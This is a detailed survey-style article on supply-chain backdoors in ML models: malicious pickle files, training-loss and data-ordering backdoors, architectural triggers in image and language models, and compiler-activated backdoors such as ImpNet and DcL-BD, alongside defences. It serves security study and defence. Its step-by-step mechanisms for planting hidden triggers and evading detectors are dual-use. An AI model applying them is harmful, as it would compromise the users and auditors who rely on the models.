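Software can also block any instruction that is not on an approved list. PyTorch added this option, called weights-only loading, in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. It allows a small set of functions that PyTorch needs to rebuild a model's weights, and stops with an error if the file uses anything else.

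Some harmless models need functions that weights-only loading blocks. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4 per cent), weights-only loading would have rejected at least one model. Some library maintainers have responded by turning the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so in its own loading function, so users who follow the instructions for a Flair model lose the protection without choosing to. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers in the projects they studied also often bypassed security settings. None of the recurring code patterns they extracted checked where a model had come from.

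Weights-only loading has also had flaws. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a critical one, made public that April, that let a model file run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with weights-only loading switched on. The person who found it noted in the advisory, which OSV lists, that PyTorch's documentation had called this way of loading files safe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

Another flaw followed in January 2026. In PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*. Three days after the flaw was published, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of it, according to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database. PyTorch could fix both flaws with an update, though users who keep an old version remain exposed. It could not fix pickle's general ability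 to call functions the same way.

PickleBall, a system developed by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of approved functions for each kind of model. It analyses the source code of the model's library to work out which functions a legitimate model of that kind would need. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes a dummy that raises an error only if it is used, so a harmless model can still load with a few unapproved imports it never uses.

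Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall against weights-only loading and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall's advantage over weights-only loading varied widely between libraries. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 Flair models, while weights-only loading loaded none, but it loaded only 15 of 51 models from YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library. It increased file loading times by a median of 1.75 per cent.

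The perfect scores against malicious models deserve some caution. All but two of the 84 models came from earlier scans of Hugging Face, so the test mainly measured protection against attacks that somebody had already caught. (Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 and concluded that it was harmless.) An attacker who knew the approved list might also do damage by combining permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not claim to have ruled it out.

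PickleBall explicitly excludes tampering with the loading library from the attacks it tries to stop, and DITTO assumes that the user's machine-learning framework is sound. Stawinski and Khan's access to PyTorch's build system could have made a malicious release possible. Such a release would not need a malicious model file and could skip the check. PickleBall also derives its list of approved functions from the library's source code, so it could approve a malicious function that an attacker had added in the right place.

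### Safetensors and the converter

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, removes the instructions. A safetensors file consists mainly of a header, which describes the contents, and the raw numbers of the weights. Loading software reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted version of the format, explains that safetensors was designed to hold only data, with no executable logic. Kellas and colleagues call the format secure, citing independent security audits, and Trail of Bits recommends it as protection against Sleepy Pickle.

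Models already in pickle format need converting, and Hugging Face offered an online service to do this. Converting a pickle file in the ordinary way requires loading it, which runs whatever instructions it contains. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious PyTorch model to compromise the service. The Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* quotes HiddenLayer's conclusion that the attacker could then hijack any model users submitted for conversion and send malicious changes from the service to any repository on the site. The repository's owner could accept or reject those changes.

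The converter had become a build tool in Thompson's sense. A compromised converter could alter a clean model's weights and return a valid safetensors file that contained no code. The file would pass a format check, so someone would have to compare its weights with the original's to detect the change. That means opening the pickle file with a different tool, preferably on an isolated machine.

Pickle is becoming less common among new models, but many older files remain in use. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 21 per cent offered no other format. The latest measurement, by Qin and colleagues, covers 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 929 (9.3 per cent) contained pickle-based models, and the most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads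 a month. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the later study excluded older repositories.

Even a repository with safetensors weights can contain pickle files. Publishers often keep the pickle version of a model after converting it, and Kellas and colleagues found that people who adapt a large language model sometimes add a pickle file of their training settings.

### What safetensors leaves open

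To run a model, a computer needs its weights and code that specifies which operations to perform with them. This code usually comes from an installed library, but some publishers supply their own Python files with the model, and the loading software may download and run them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) studies this code and notes that it runs when the model loads, even if the weights are stored in safetensors, a format that itself prevents code execution. An attacker can also build a backdoor into the model's architecture, the arrangement of its operations, without leaving any trace in the weights.

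The weights can also contain a backdoor. Childress and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others showing that some backdoored weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, so even someone with full access to the model may be unable to find the backdoor. An attacker can introduce such a backdoor during training or by editing the weights afterwards, and saving the model as safetensors does not remove it.

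## Can training code or a data loader plant a backdoor while the data stay clean?

The best-known way to plant a backdoor during training is to poison the data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a few bright pixels, to some of the training images and gives them all the same wrong label, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. A team that has inspected its dataset and recorded its hash has some protection, because poisoning the data later would change the hash.

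However, the hash covers only the files on disk. A data loader selects and alters examples on their way to the model, and training code determines how the model changes in response. An attacker who controls this software can plant a backdoor without changing the stored data.

### A second objective in the loss function

During training, a loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones, and the training code adjusts the weights to reduce that number. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, tampered with this step alone. Their code takes each batch of examples as it arrives, makes copies in memory with the trigger added and the labels changed, and measures the model's loss on those too. It then returns a weighted sum:

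*loss* = *a* × (loss on the real task) + *b* × (loss on the backdoor task)

The rest of the training code works normally and reduces both parts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. This makes it hard to choose *a* and *b* in advance. If *b* is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model will perform badly on its intended task. The malicious code therefore calculates both numbers during training, using an existing method for balancing conflicting objectives.

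The attack worked on ResNet18, a fairly small image-recognition network, trained on the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet. The model labelled 99 per cent of images containing a nine-pixel pattern as "hen", and its accuracy on ordinary images was 65.3 per cent with or without the attack. When the researchers started from an already trained model, a single pixel was enough, and accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.9 per cent.

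They also attacked RoBERTa, a language model with 82 million parameters, while training it to judge whether film reviews were positive. When a review mentioned the director Ed Wood, the backdoored model rated it positive 98 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent, while its overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The attacker does not need to supply the trigger, since any reviewer who mentions Wood's name can set off the backdoor.

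The attack slows training and uses more memory. An attacker can limit this by altering one batch in ten or waiting until training is nearly finished, and users often don't know how long a run should take. A reviewer could still find the malicious code in the source. Automated tests might miss it, because in the three popular PyTorch projects that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

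Reading the repository would not reveal the malicious code if the attacker changed only the published package, as happened with PyTorch Lightning. The attacker could also restore the clean loss function after training. The backdoor would remain in the weights, much as Thompson's remained in the compiler binary after he restored its source. But retraining the model from scratch with clean code would remove it.

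### Choosing among clean examples

A data loader can plant a backdoor without adding a trigger to any image that it passes to the model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, exploited the way a model learns from batches. For each example, the training code calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It averages the gradients over the batch and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

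*new weights* = *old weights* − *step size* × *average gradient*

Only the average gradient of a batch affects the weights, so two batches with the same average change the model in the same way, even if they have no images in common.

In a model with only two weights, trained on batches of two images, the attacker might calculate that a poisoned batch would have an average gradient of (3, −1). Two of the clean images have gradients of (5, 1) and (1, −3), which also average (3, −1), so a batch of these two images changes the weights exactly as the poisoned batch would.

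This works only if the clean gradients vary enough. If they were all multiples of (1, 2), their averages would be too, and no selection could produce (3, −1). Real networks have millions of weights, so an exact match is infeasible. The malicious loader instead makes a poisoned batch in memory, calculates its gradient, compares it with the gradients of 300 randomly assembled clean batches, and gives the model the clean batch with the closest gradient. An imperfect match is enough because the errors matter less over several batches.

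A loader that has no access to the model it is attacking trains a substitute model on the same batches and uses the substitute's gradients. Shumailov and colleagues tested the attack with and without this access on VGG16, an image-recognition network, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The table gives their results for batches of 32 images and a trigger that covers the whole image with a flag-like pattern.

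| What the model was trained on | Triggered images given the attacker's label | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Random clean batches | 10.9% | 79.6% |
| Batches containing the trigger | 99.7% | 73.3% |
| Chosen clean batches, with access to the model | 91.0% | 78.5% |
| Chosen clean batches, with a substitute model | 56.3% | 80.2% |

The attack reduced accuracy only slightly, but its success rate varied widely with the label the attacker chose. The standard deviation was 13 percentage points when the attacker had access to the model and almost 20 when the attacker used a substitute model. A different trigger, made of nine white lines, succeeded much less often, 33.9 per cent of the time with access and 17.6 per cent with a substitute.

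The backdoor version of this attack, which is usually described as reordering, also selects which examples the model receives, so some may appear twice and others not at all. An independent record of what the loader delivered could reveal this, though the difference would be small because most models learned the backdoor after three to five chosen batches. A log written by the loader would not help, because the attacker controls the loader.

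Strict reordering, in which the model receives every example once, instead reduced the model's accuracy. Sorting whole batches by their loss lowered a ResNet-18 model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5 per cent to between 78 and 80 per cent, and sorting individual images into new batches lowered it almost to chance. When the loader formed fresh batches in each pass through the data, sorting whole batches lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points, but sorting individual images could still ruin the model.

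*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested a much smaller intervention, in which the attacker chose only the first 20 to 100 of 60,000 training examples. Accuracy fell modestly, and the model still learned. A team would probably notice a severe loss of accuracy, so these attacks are better suited to sabotage than to planting something that must stay hidden.

### Tampered randomness and altered images

Training software uses random numbers to shuffle data, among other things. A random-number generator alone could not search for matching gradients, because it has access to neither the images nor the model. But Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that it can corrupt a safety check. Their attack makes a model appear more robust than it is, but does not put a backdoor in it.

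They attacked randomised smoothing, which estimates how far someone could alter an image before the model's answer might change. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image and counts the answers. If the most common answer has probability *p* and the runner-up has probability *q*, the certified safe distance is

*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)),

where *σ* is the spread of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The formula assumes normally distributed noise, which is positive as often as negative.

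Dahiya and colleagues altered the default random number generator in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. The generator produces 64-bit numbers, and one bit in each determines whether the noise is positive or negative. The strongest version of the attack made the noise always positive.

They tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-110, another image-recognition network. The certified distance rose by a factor of up to 81, and more than doubled for 18 per cent of the images they compared. The US standards institute, NIST, has a standard test suite for random-number generators, which did not detect the tampering at the suite's default settings.

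Dahiya and colleagues say that none of their generator attacks changed accuracy enough for a user to notice, but this is doubtful for the strongest one. In a simpler test, they replaced the noise directly with the same all-positive distribution, and the number of correct answers fell from 374 to 314 out of 500. A milder generator attack, which made only some of the negative values positive, still inflated the certified distance by up to 18 times.

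A more direct way to plant a backdoor is through data augmentation, the common practice of randomly rotating, flipping or otherwise altering training images so that a model learns to cope with variety. The code often comes from an outside library, and it normally alters images anyway. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested three malicious versions of such code in *Augmentation Backdoors*.

The simplest attack rotates some images by 45 degrees and changes their labels, so that the rotation becomes the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 model gave every rotated test image the attacker's label, and its accuracy on clean images was 94.7 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent without the attack. Anyone who compared the labels before and after augmentation would see the change.

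The second version hides the backdoor in the weights of a neural network that generates extra training images. The labels stay the same, and reading the code does not reveal the backdoor. In the best result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trigger worked 99.7 per cent of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell from 99.3 to 83.3 per cent. Accuracy fell much further on a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, so this version is hardly practical in its present form.

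The third attack uses the gradient-matching idea from the ordering attack. AugMix, an existing augmentation method, blends several altered copies of an image in random proportions. The malicious version chooses proportions that make the batch's gradient resemble that of a poisoned batch. Each image keeps its correct label and could have come from the genuine AugMix. The backdoor worked on 95.8 per cent of images containing the trigger, and clean accuracy fell from 83.8 to 79.1 per cent.

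Rance and colleagues present this as an improvement on the best result from data ordering. The comparison is not quite even, because they used a different network and their substitute model had the same architecture as the target. The search also slows training noticeably, and someone reading the source code carefully could find it.

### A backdoor in the model's definition

The backdoors in trained models described so far end up in the weights, so retraining from scratch with clean tools removes them. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put one in the model's architecture instead. Developers often copy architecture code from an open-source project and train the model on their own data, and in this attack they copy the backdoor along with the code.

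The researchers added a direct connection from the input image to a late layer of the network. Fixed mathematical functions on this connection detect a small black-and-white checkerboard. One function gives a large value for white pixels and another for black pixels, each averaged over a three-by-three-pixel patch. The code multiplies the two results, so the product is large only where both colours occur in the same patch. It then adds the product to the network's normal signals. The product is close to zero for most images, but a checkerboard makes it large enough to overwhelm those signals.

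The researchers tested the backdoor on VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16. The backdoored network classified 80.2 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 81.4 per cent for an unmodified network. When the images had the checkerboard in a corner, its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten categories. These figures come from the best of 50 attempts, which is reasonable for an attacker who can choose which model to publish.

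They then discarded the weights and retrained the network on photographs of twelve celebrities. This removed two conventional backdoors, which were stored in the weights, but the architectural one survived. In the example they show, the model identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. Training cannot remove the detector because the detector has no adjustable weights. Childress and colleagues warn that cleaning the data, resetting the weights or fine-tuning (further training on new data) will not remove such a backdoor.

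The attacker could make this model fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also point out that a simple defence is to reject any architecture with a direct path from input to output that bypasses the trainable layers.

### From small models to language models

Most of these experiments used image-recognition networks that are tiny by current standards, and even the RoBERTa model was small. Some of the attacks would scale better than others. A malicious loss function needs only a few extra calculations for each batch it alters, but the ordering attack needs gradients for hundreds of candidate batches, which would be hard to hide when training a large language model. Shumailov and colleagues argue, however, that a larger dataset helps the attacker by offering more clean examples to choose from.

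There seems to be no published demonstration of a backdoor planted in a large language model purely by choosing or ordering clean data. The closest evidence involves poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack during fine-tuning worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly, and that enough clean training afterwards reduced its success almost to zero. The order of training data therefore matters for language models too, but this does not show that clean examples alone would be enough to plant a backdoor.

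*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes ShadowMask, an attack on language models that learn to fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. ShadowMask modifies the training procedure, but it also poisons some of the examples (0.1 to 2.5 per cent in the tests), so it is closer to the malicious loss function than to the ordering attack.

Architectural backdoors have come closest to current models. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) added a module that disrupts the model with random noise when it detects trigger words. According to the paper, the backdoor survived fine-tuning and retraining.

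Servers often process several users' requests together in one batch. The backdoor in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) let one user's request read or control the output for another user in the same batch.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) attacked models that handle both images and text, including LLaVA and the more recent Qwen3-VL. They used two small sets of prompts, one ordinary and one containing the idea they wanted to introduce, such as violence or a particular brand. They averaged the model's internal signals for each set and took the difference between the two averages. The altered model adds this difference to its signals whenever the trigger appears in the text. The trigger can be a character that looks like a common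 letter but has a different character code, so users are unlikely to type it by accident.

Unlike the 2022 design, this lets the attacker control how the model's output changes. The researchers report that it worked in several model families and on tasks including answering questions about images. It probably would not survive retraining from scratch, however, because the stored difference works only with the weights from which the attacker calculated it.

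### Code supplied with a dataset or model

A developer can run a stranger's loader without installing a malicious package. Many datasets on Hugging Face used to include a Python script for reading their files, which the company's Datasets library downloaded and ran. Such a script could do anything the user's account allowed, including stealing credentials. It could also change the examples before they reached the model, while the data files still matched their published hashes.

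In 2024 Hugging Face made the library run these scripts only with the user's explicit permission. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for them. Users of current versions can no longer be attacked this way, but many older projects depend on earlier versions.

Hugging Face has not done the same for models. Its Transformers library can still run Python files that come with a model if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. The option exists because new architectures often appear before the library supports them. These files define the model's architecture, so an attacker could put an architectural backdoor in them. A scanner that looks for suspicious network connections or file access would probably miss it, since the backdoor consists of ordinary arithmetic. Users can pin the code to one version so that the publisher's later changes don't reach them, but they still have to check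 that version themselves.

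## Can a compiler put a backdoor into a clean model?

After a team has checked its data, training code and model definition, it usually still runs the model through an ML compiler before anyone uses it. Two experiments show how a backdoor can appear at this step. In *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), the attacker controls the compiler and the model is clean. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses unmodified release versions of the compilers, and the attacker supplies the model instead.

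### From graph to machine code

An ML compiler starts with the model as a graph. Each point is an operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, and each connection carries a result to the next operation. The compiler simplifies this graph, for instance by fusing neighbouring operations into one so that the chip does not have to write a result to memory and immediately read it back.

The compiler then translates each operation into operator code, which specifies the loops, memory use and which work can run in parallel. Finally, a backend for the chip turns the operator code into machine code. TVM, an open-source compiler used in both experiments, has one language for the graph and another for operator code. It can keep the graph as a file that a separate program executes at run time, or compile everything in advance into a single binary.

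Many developers cannot skip compilation. Chen and colleagues note that a PyTorch model often will not run on a phone until it is compiled. Clifford and colleagues point out that there is usually no way to show that the compiled binary still computes what the original model did.

### A compiler that adds a detector

Clifford and colleagues altered one function in TVM so that it added a small detector to the graph of any model it compiled. The detector checks the input for the trigger and produces a number *d*, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The altered graph then combines two answers, in effect like this:

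*output* = (1 − *d*) × (the model's answer) + *d* × (the attacker's answer)

When *d* is 0, the second term is zero and the model's own answer is unchanged. The multiplication does the job of an "if" statement, so none appears in the graph. The researchers had TVM compile everything ahead of time, because anyone could have read the extra operations if the graph had been in a separate file.

They describe three ways such a backdoor could reach a victim. In the simplest, the victim downloads a model that somebody else has already compiled, as happens whenever a phone app includes one. The researchers concede that an attacker in this position could just as easily distribute a model with some other backdoor.

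In the scenario closest to Thompson's, the victim installs a compiler binary, or uses a company's compilation service, without checking how the supplier built the compiler. The compiler then adds a backdoor to every clean model the victim compiles. Retraining does not help, because the compiler adds the backdoor again when the victim compiles the retrained model.

An attacker could also offer the developers of a genuine compiler useful code, such as a backend for an unsupported chip, and hide the insertion in it. Success would depend on how carefully the developers review contributions and whether they accept binary files. A backend runs after the compiler has finished with the graph, so this attacker would have to add the detector to the operator code rather than the graph.

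### A trigger made of repetition

The detector does not search for a particular word or picture. It checks whether one value, whatever it may be, recurs at certain positions and nowhere between them. The attacker chooses a mask, a short list of ones and zeros *s*₁ … *s*ₘ. An input *x* contains the trigger if there is some value *A* and some starting point *t* such that, for every position *i* in the mask,

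*x*ₜ₊ᵢ = *A* exactly when *s*ᵢ = 1.

With the mask 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the words "and cold rain and hail and" would set off the backdoor. So would any other six words in which the first, fourth and sixth were the same and the others differed from them. This helps an attacker inside the compiler, because a compiled language model often receives text that another program has already split into numbered pieces, called tokens, and the detector can recognise repeated tokens without access to the text they stand for.

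Clifford and colleagues tried this on a filter for harmful text. The filter flagged a threatening passage but passed a very similar one that contained seven suitably spaced "and"s. The same compiled model also responded when they replaced some of the spaces in an existing text with blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces and which the filter's tokenizer converted to its "unknown" token. The braille method works on any text, but a defender can spot the odd characters more easily than the "and"s.

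For images, the researchers picked a 10-by-10-pixel patch in an area of even colour. They set each pixel's red, green and blue values either to the patch's average or to one step away from it, a difference too small to see.

They measure how hard a trigger is to guess by its entropy, the number of yes-or-no guesses that someone who knew its general form would need to find it. If each distance between "and"s can take *K* values and the trigger fixes *Q* of them, there are *K* × *K* × … × *K* = *K*^*Q* possible triggers, and the entropy is

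*E* = log₂(*K*^*Q*) = *Q* × log₂ *K*.

For *K* = 9 and *Q* = 7, there are 4,782,969 possibilities, or about 22 bits. The formula takes *Q* to be the number of "and"s, but seven words have only six gaps between them, so the figure is nearer 19 bits unless the mask also fixes a distance before the first or after the last. Either figure makes an accidental match rare, and the researchers found none in the whole of Wikipedia. They claim only that the trigger would defeat a casual defender, and a tester who already knew *K* and *Q* could try every combination.

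The image trigger is far stronger, with 300 bits of entropy. Each of its 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 colour values either equals the chosen value or does not, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many for any tester to search.

### What the backdoor looks like in the binary

ImpNet's backdoor worked every time the trigger was present and did not reduce the models' accuracy on clean inputs. This is less surprising than it would be for a backdoor the model had to learn, because the detector is an exact rule, and an attacker who controls the compiler can add any rule to the compiled program.

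The more informative test checked whether anyone could find the backdoor afterwards. The researchers compiled BERT, a language model, for an ordinary processor and examined the binary with Ghidra, which translates machine code into a form people can read. The backdoor did not change the program's top-level structure, but one lower-level function made three extra calls, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The whole model came to tens of thousands of lines.

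The names of the extra functions were a hint, since one contained the words "sliding window". An attacker who distributes the finished binary could remove the names, and their absence would not stand out, because Ghidra had already failed to name 114 functions in this binary. Clifford and colleagues conclude that finding the backdoor in a binary is possible for someone who knows exactly what to look for and intractable otherwise. It would be easier for a defender who could compile the same model with a trustworthy copy of TVM and compare the two binaries.

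They also designed a version that would be harder to find by reading the code. Two parallel threads would write to the same place in memory, one with the model's answer and the other with the attacker's. A trigger in the input would slow the attacker's thread so that it wrote last and overwrote the model's answer. This version did not work because TVM turned the parallel loop into a sequential one.

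TVM compiles models, not its own source, so the altered compiler does not copy the attack into later versions of itself. Installing a clean copy of TVM and recompiling the model removes the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues' attack has an equivalent of the rule Thompson used to alter the login program, but not of the rule he used to reinsert the attack whenever the compiler was recompiled.

### Defences against a malicious compiler

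Most methods for finding backdoors examine the training data, the weights or the model's answers to ordinary inputs. None of these reveals ImpNet, which adds nothing to the data or the weights and doesn't change the answers to ordinary inputs. Compiler developers test their work by making harmless changes to a model and checking that the compiled versions still give the same answers. This catches mistakes, but it would miss the backdoor unless a test input happened to contain the trigger. A signature on the compiled model would show only who had approved it.

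Clifford and colleagues consider it more promising to run the model twice, once on the real input and once with a little random noise added. The noise would disrupt a delicate trigger pattern, so two very different outputs would suggest that the input contains a trigger. This defence doubles the computation needed to use the model, and the two runs must be entirely separate, because a malicious compiler that handled both together could backdoor the pair. An attacker can also evade the defence by giving the trigger enough redundancy to survive the noise.

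Another idea is to compile each layer of the model separately, so that the compiler never has access to both the true input and the final output at once. An attacker might get around this by making each layer copy the trigger into an unimportant part of its output, where the next layer's detector would pick it up. Using a different compiler for each layer would make this harder, but the researchers advise against it because every additional compiler is one more program to attack. They also argue that an infected compiler for the first layer could do serious damage on its own.

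Reading the compiler's source can stop an attacker who contributes malicious code to it, but not one who supplies a doctored binary. Someone would have to read the source line by line, since automated tools would help little: they look for errors such as misuse of memory, and ImpNet's code contains none.

The researchers therefore urge people who depend on a model for safety to refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify. They also urge compiler developers to guard their source closely, even if that means supporting fewer chips. Few organisations could fully follow the advice to model users. Even an open compiler for NVIDIA hardware, for example, relies on NVIDIA's closed assembler.

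### Why an honest compiler changes the numbers

A computer stores fractions and very large numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The order of the operations can therefore change the result. In the 32-bit format that many models use, which keeps about seven decimal digits,

(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1.

In the first case, 100,000,001 has too many digits to store, so the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for such numbers, is not associative. Unlike in ordinary addition, the way the terms are grouped can change the result.

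The errors are usually much smaller than this. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used two NVIDIA GPUs to sum the squares of the numbers in a 100-by-100 grid, each equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1. An A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905, because the software for each chip groups the terms differently.

An ML compiler also regroups terms as one way to make a model faster. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a tiny model computes ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, and TVM fuses this into 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but the rounding differs.

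Chen and colleagues define three senses in which a compiled model can be equivalent to the original. In the table, *M*(*x*) is the original model's scores for each category on an input *x*, and *C*(*x*) is the compiled model's scores.

| Kind of equivalence | What must hold | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) | All possible inputs |
| Decision | *M*(*x*) and *C*(*x*) give the same category the highest score | All possible inputs |
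| Observable decision | *M*(*x*) and *C*(*x*) give the same category the highest score | A finite sample |

Researchers compared the original and compiled versions of three models on 100 random images per model, using three compilers on two kinds of hardware. The scores always differed somewhere, by about a millionth at most, so the compilers failed the semantic test. They passed the observable test because the top category was always the same. No finite set of tests can establish that the top category will match on every input (decision equivalence), and an attacker can exploit the inputs that nobody tried.

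### Turning a rounding error into a backdoor

Chen and colleagues' attack, DcL-BD, produces a model that ignores the trigger until someone compiles it. A difference of a millionth hardly ever changes an answer, so the researchers enlarge its effect at an activation layer, a step in the network that typically passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose the trigger produces the value 7.000000 just before this layer in the original model and 7.000002 in the compiled one. (These figures are invented.) The attacker makes the model subtract 7.000001 before the layer. The original model now has a negative number, which the layer turns into zero, while the compiled model has a small positive number, which passes through. The attacker can train the later layers to treat any positive number here as a signal.

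The attacker first searches for a small image patch, the trigger, that pushes the values before the activation layer well above those that clean images produce. Next, the attacker chooses the number to subtract, which Chen and colleagues call the guard-bias. It must be above the values from clean images and from the original model, and below the value that the trigger produces in the compiled model. Last, the attacker trains the later layers to give the chosen wrong answer when the signal appears and the correct answer when it doesn't. Training requires gradients, which a compiled model does not provide, so the attacker approximates them with the original model's gradients.

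When the researchers left out either of the first two steps, the trigger worked on about 66 per cent of images both before and after compilation. This is an ordinary backdoor, which an auditor could find without compiling the model.

The full attack was much better hidden. The researchers tested six image-recognition models, the largest with 21 million parameters, with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime (a compiler from Microsoft) on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as chance. After compilation, it did so for 96.6 to 100 per cent of images, which the paper's abstract rounds up to 100. On clean images, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

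Four backdoor detectors scored the uncompiled models much like clean ones, so auditing a model before compilation is not enough. The researchers did not run the detectors on the compiled models, so the results don't show whether they would miss the backdoor there. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean images by up to three percentage points, which a user would notice only by comparing the model with a clean one.

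The attack also worked on two other compilers, including NVIDIA's TensorRT, and on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, where it succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The researchers could also restrict it to a single combination of compiler and processor. One model responded to the trigger in 99.8 per cent of cases when they compiled it with torch.compile for the GPU, but only at the rate of chance with the other five combinations. An auditor who compiled that model for a CPU would not have detected the backdoor.

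Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor but did not always remove it. Its success rate on three models fell from about 100 per cent to 24, 18 and 5 per cent, compared with 10, 10 and 1 per cent for guessing.

Switching to a clean compiler, the best remedy for victims of Thompson's attack, is useless here because the compiler is already clean, and every genuine copy of it will activate the backdoor. The compiler also contains no malicious code to copy into its successor. The attacker changes only the model's weights, which the victim can read in full but cannot interpret.

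### Are there natural triggers?

Chen and colleagues also tested models that nobody had tampered with. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face with torch.compile and report finding natural triggers in 31. One of the models they studied, Microsoft's ResNet-50, had almost 230 million downloads.

To find these triggers, they adjusted an image until the model gave its top two categories almost equal scores. They then compiled the model and checked whether its answer changed. If it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values, a few at a time, as long as the answer still changed in at least 80 per cent of cases. They called the remaining pixels the trigger.

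A natural trigger is much weaker than a planted backdoor. When two scores are nearly tied, any small disturbance, including rounding, can reverse them. The model then switches between two categories it already scored about equally, whereas a planted trigger forces the attacker's label onto almost any image. Natural triggers are also large. In one example the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, about half the pixels in an image of the common size of 224 by 224.

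In the paper's tests, compiling a clean model changed its answer for at most 6 in 10,000 ordinary test images, which suggests that such ties rarely matter by accident. But the results for the 31 models show that compilation can change the decisions of even popular, clean models, and that someone who can choose the input can find cases where it does.

An attacker who can edit the model can also create a near-tie on purpose. Möller and colleagues picked one image and trained a model until its top two categories were almost tied for that image alone. They then reordered some of the weights or flipped a few bits in them until two types of GPU classified it differently. This succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time for nearly every pairing of five NVIDIA set-ups, and the altered models typically kept 99.8 per cent of their original performance. The success rate fell as the researchers targeted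 more images, and the attack became ineffective beyond four.

### The same attack on language models

Two experiments from 2026 extended the idea to language models of the kind companies run today. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven open models with one to eight billion parameters. The backdoor activated only when the model had been optimised and the input contained a trigger phrase. To create it, the researchers found a layer where the optimised and ordinary versions differed consistently, edited some of its weights to widen the difference, and trained the later layers to respond to it.

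With the compiler behind torch.compile, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 85.1 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 95.4 per cent when the optimisation stored the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which changes the arithmetic more. When models prepared for torch.compile ran on vLLM instead, a widely used program for serving language models, the average fell to 55.3 per cent, and some models lost the backdoor almost entirely.

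These averages overstate the attack's success, because every task was a choice between two answers. On one medical task, an unmodified Llama model already gave the attacker's answer to every question that contained the trigger. A fairer measure also counts how often the model answers correctly before optimisation. For Qwen3-8B, one of the newer models, the backdoor was poorly hidden, because the trigger changed the answer in 45 per cent of medical questions before optimisation, compared with 70 per cent afterwards.

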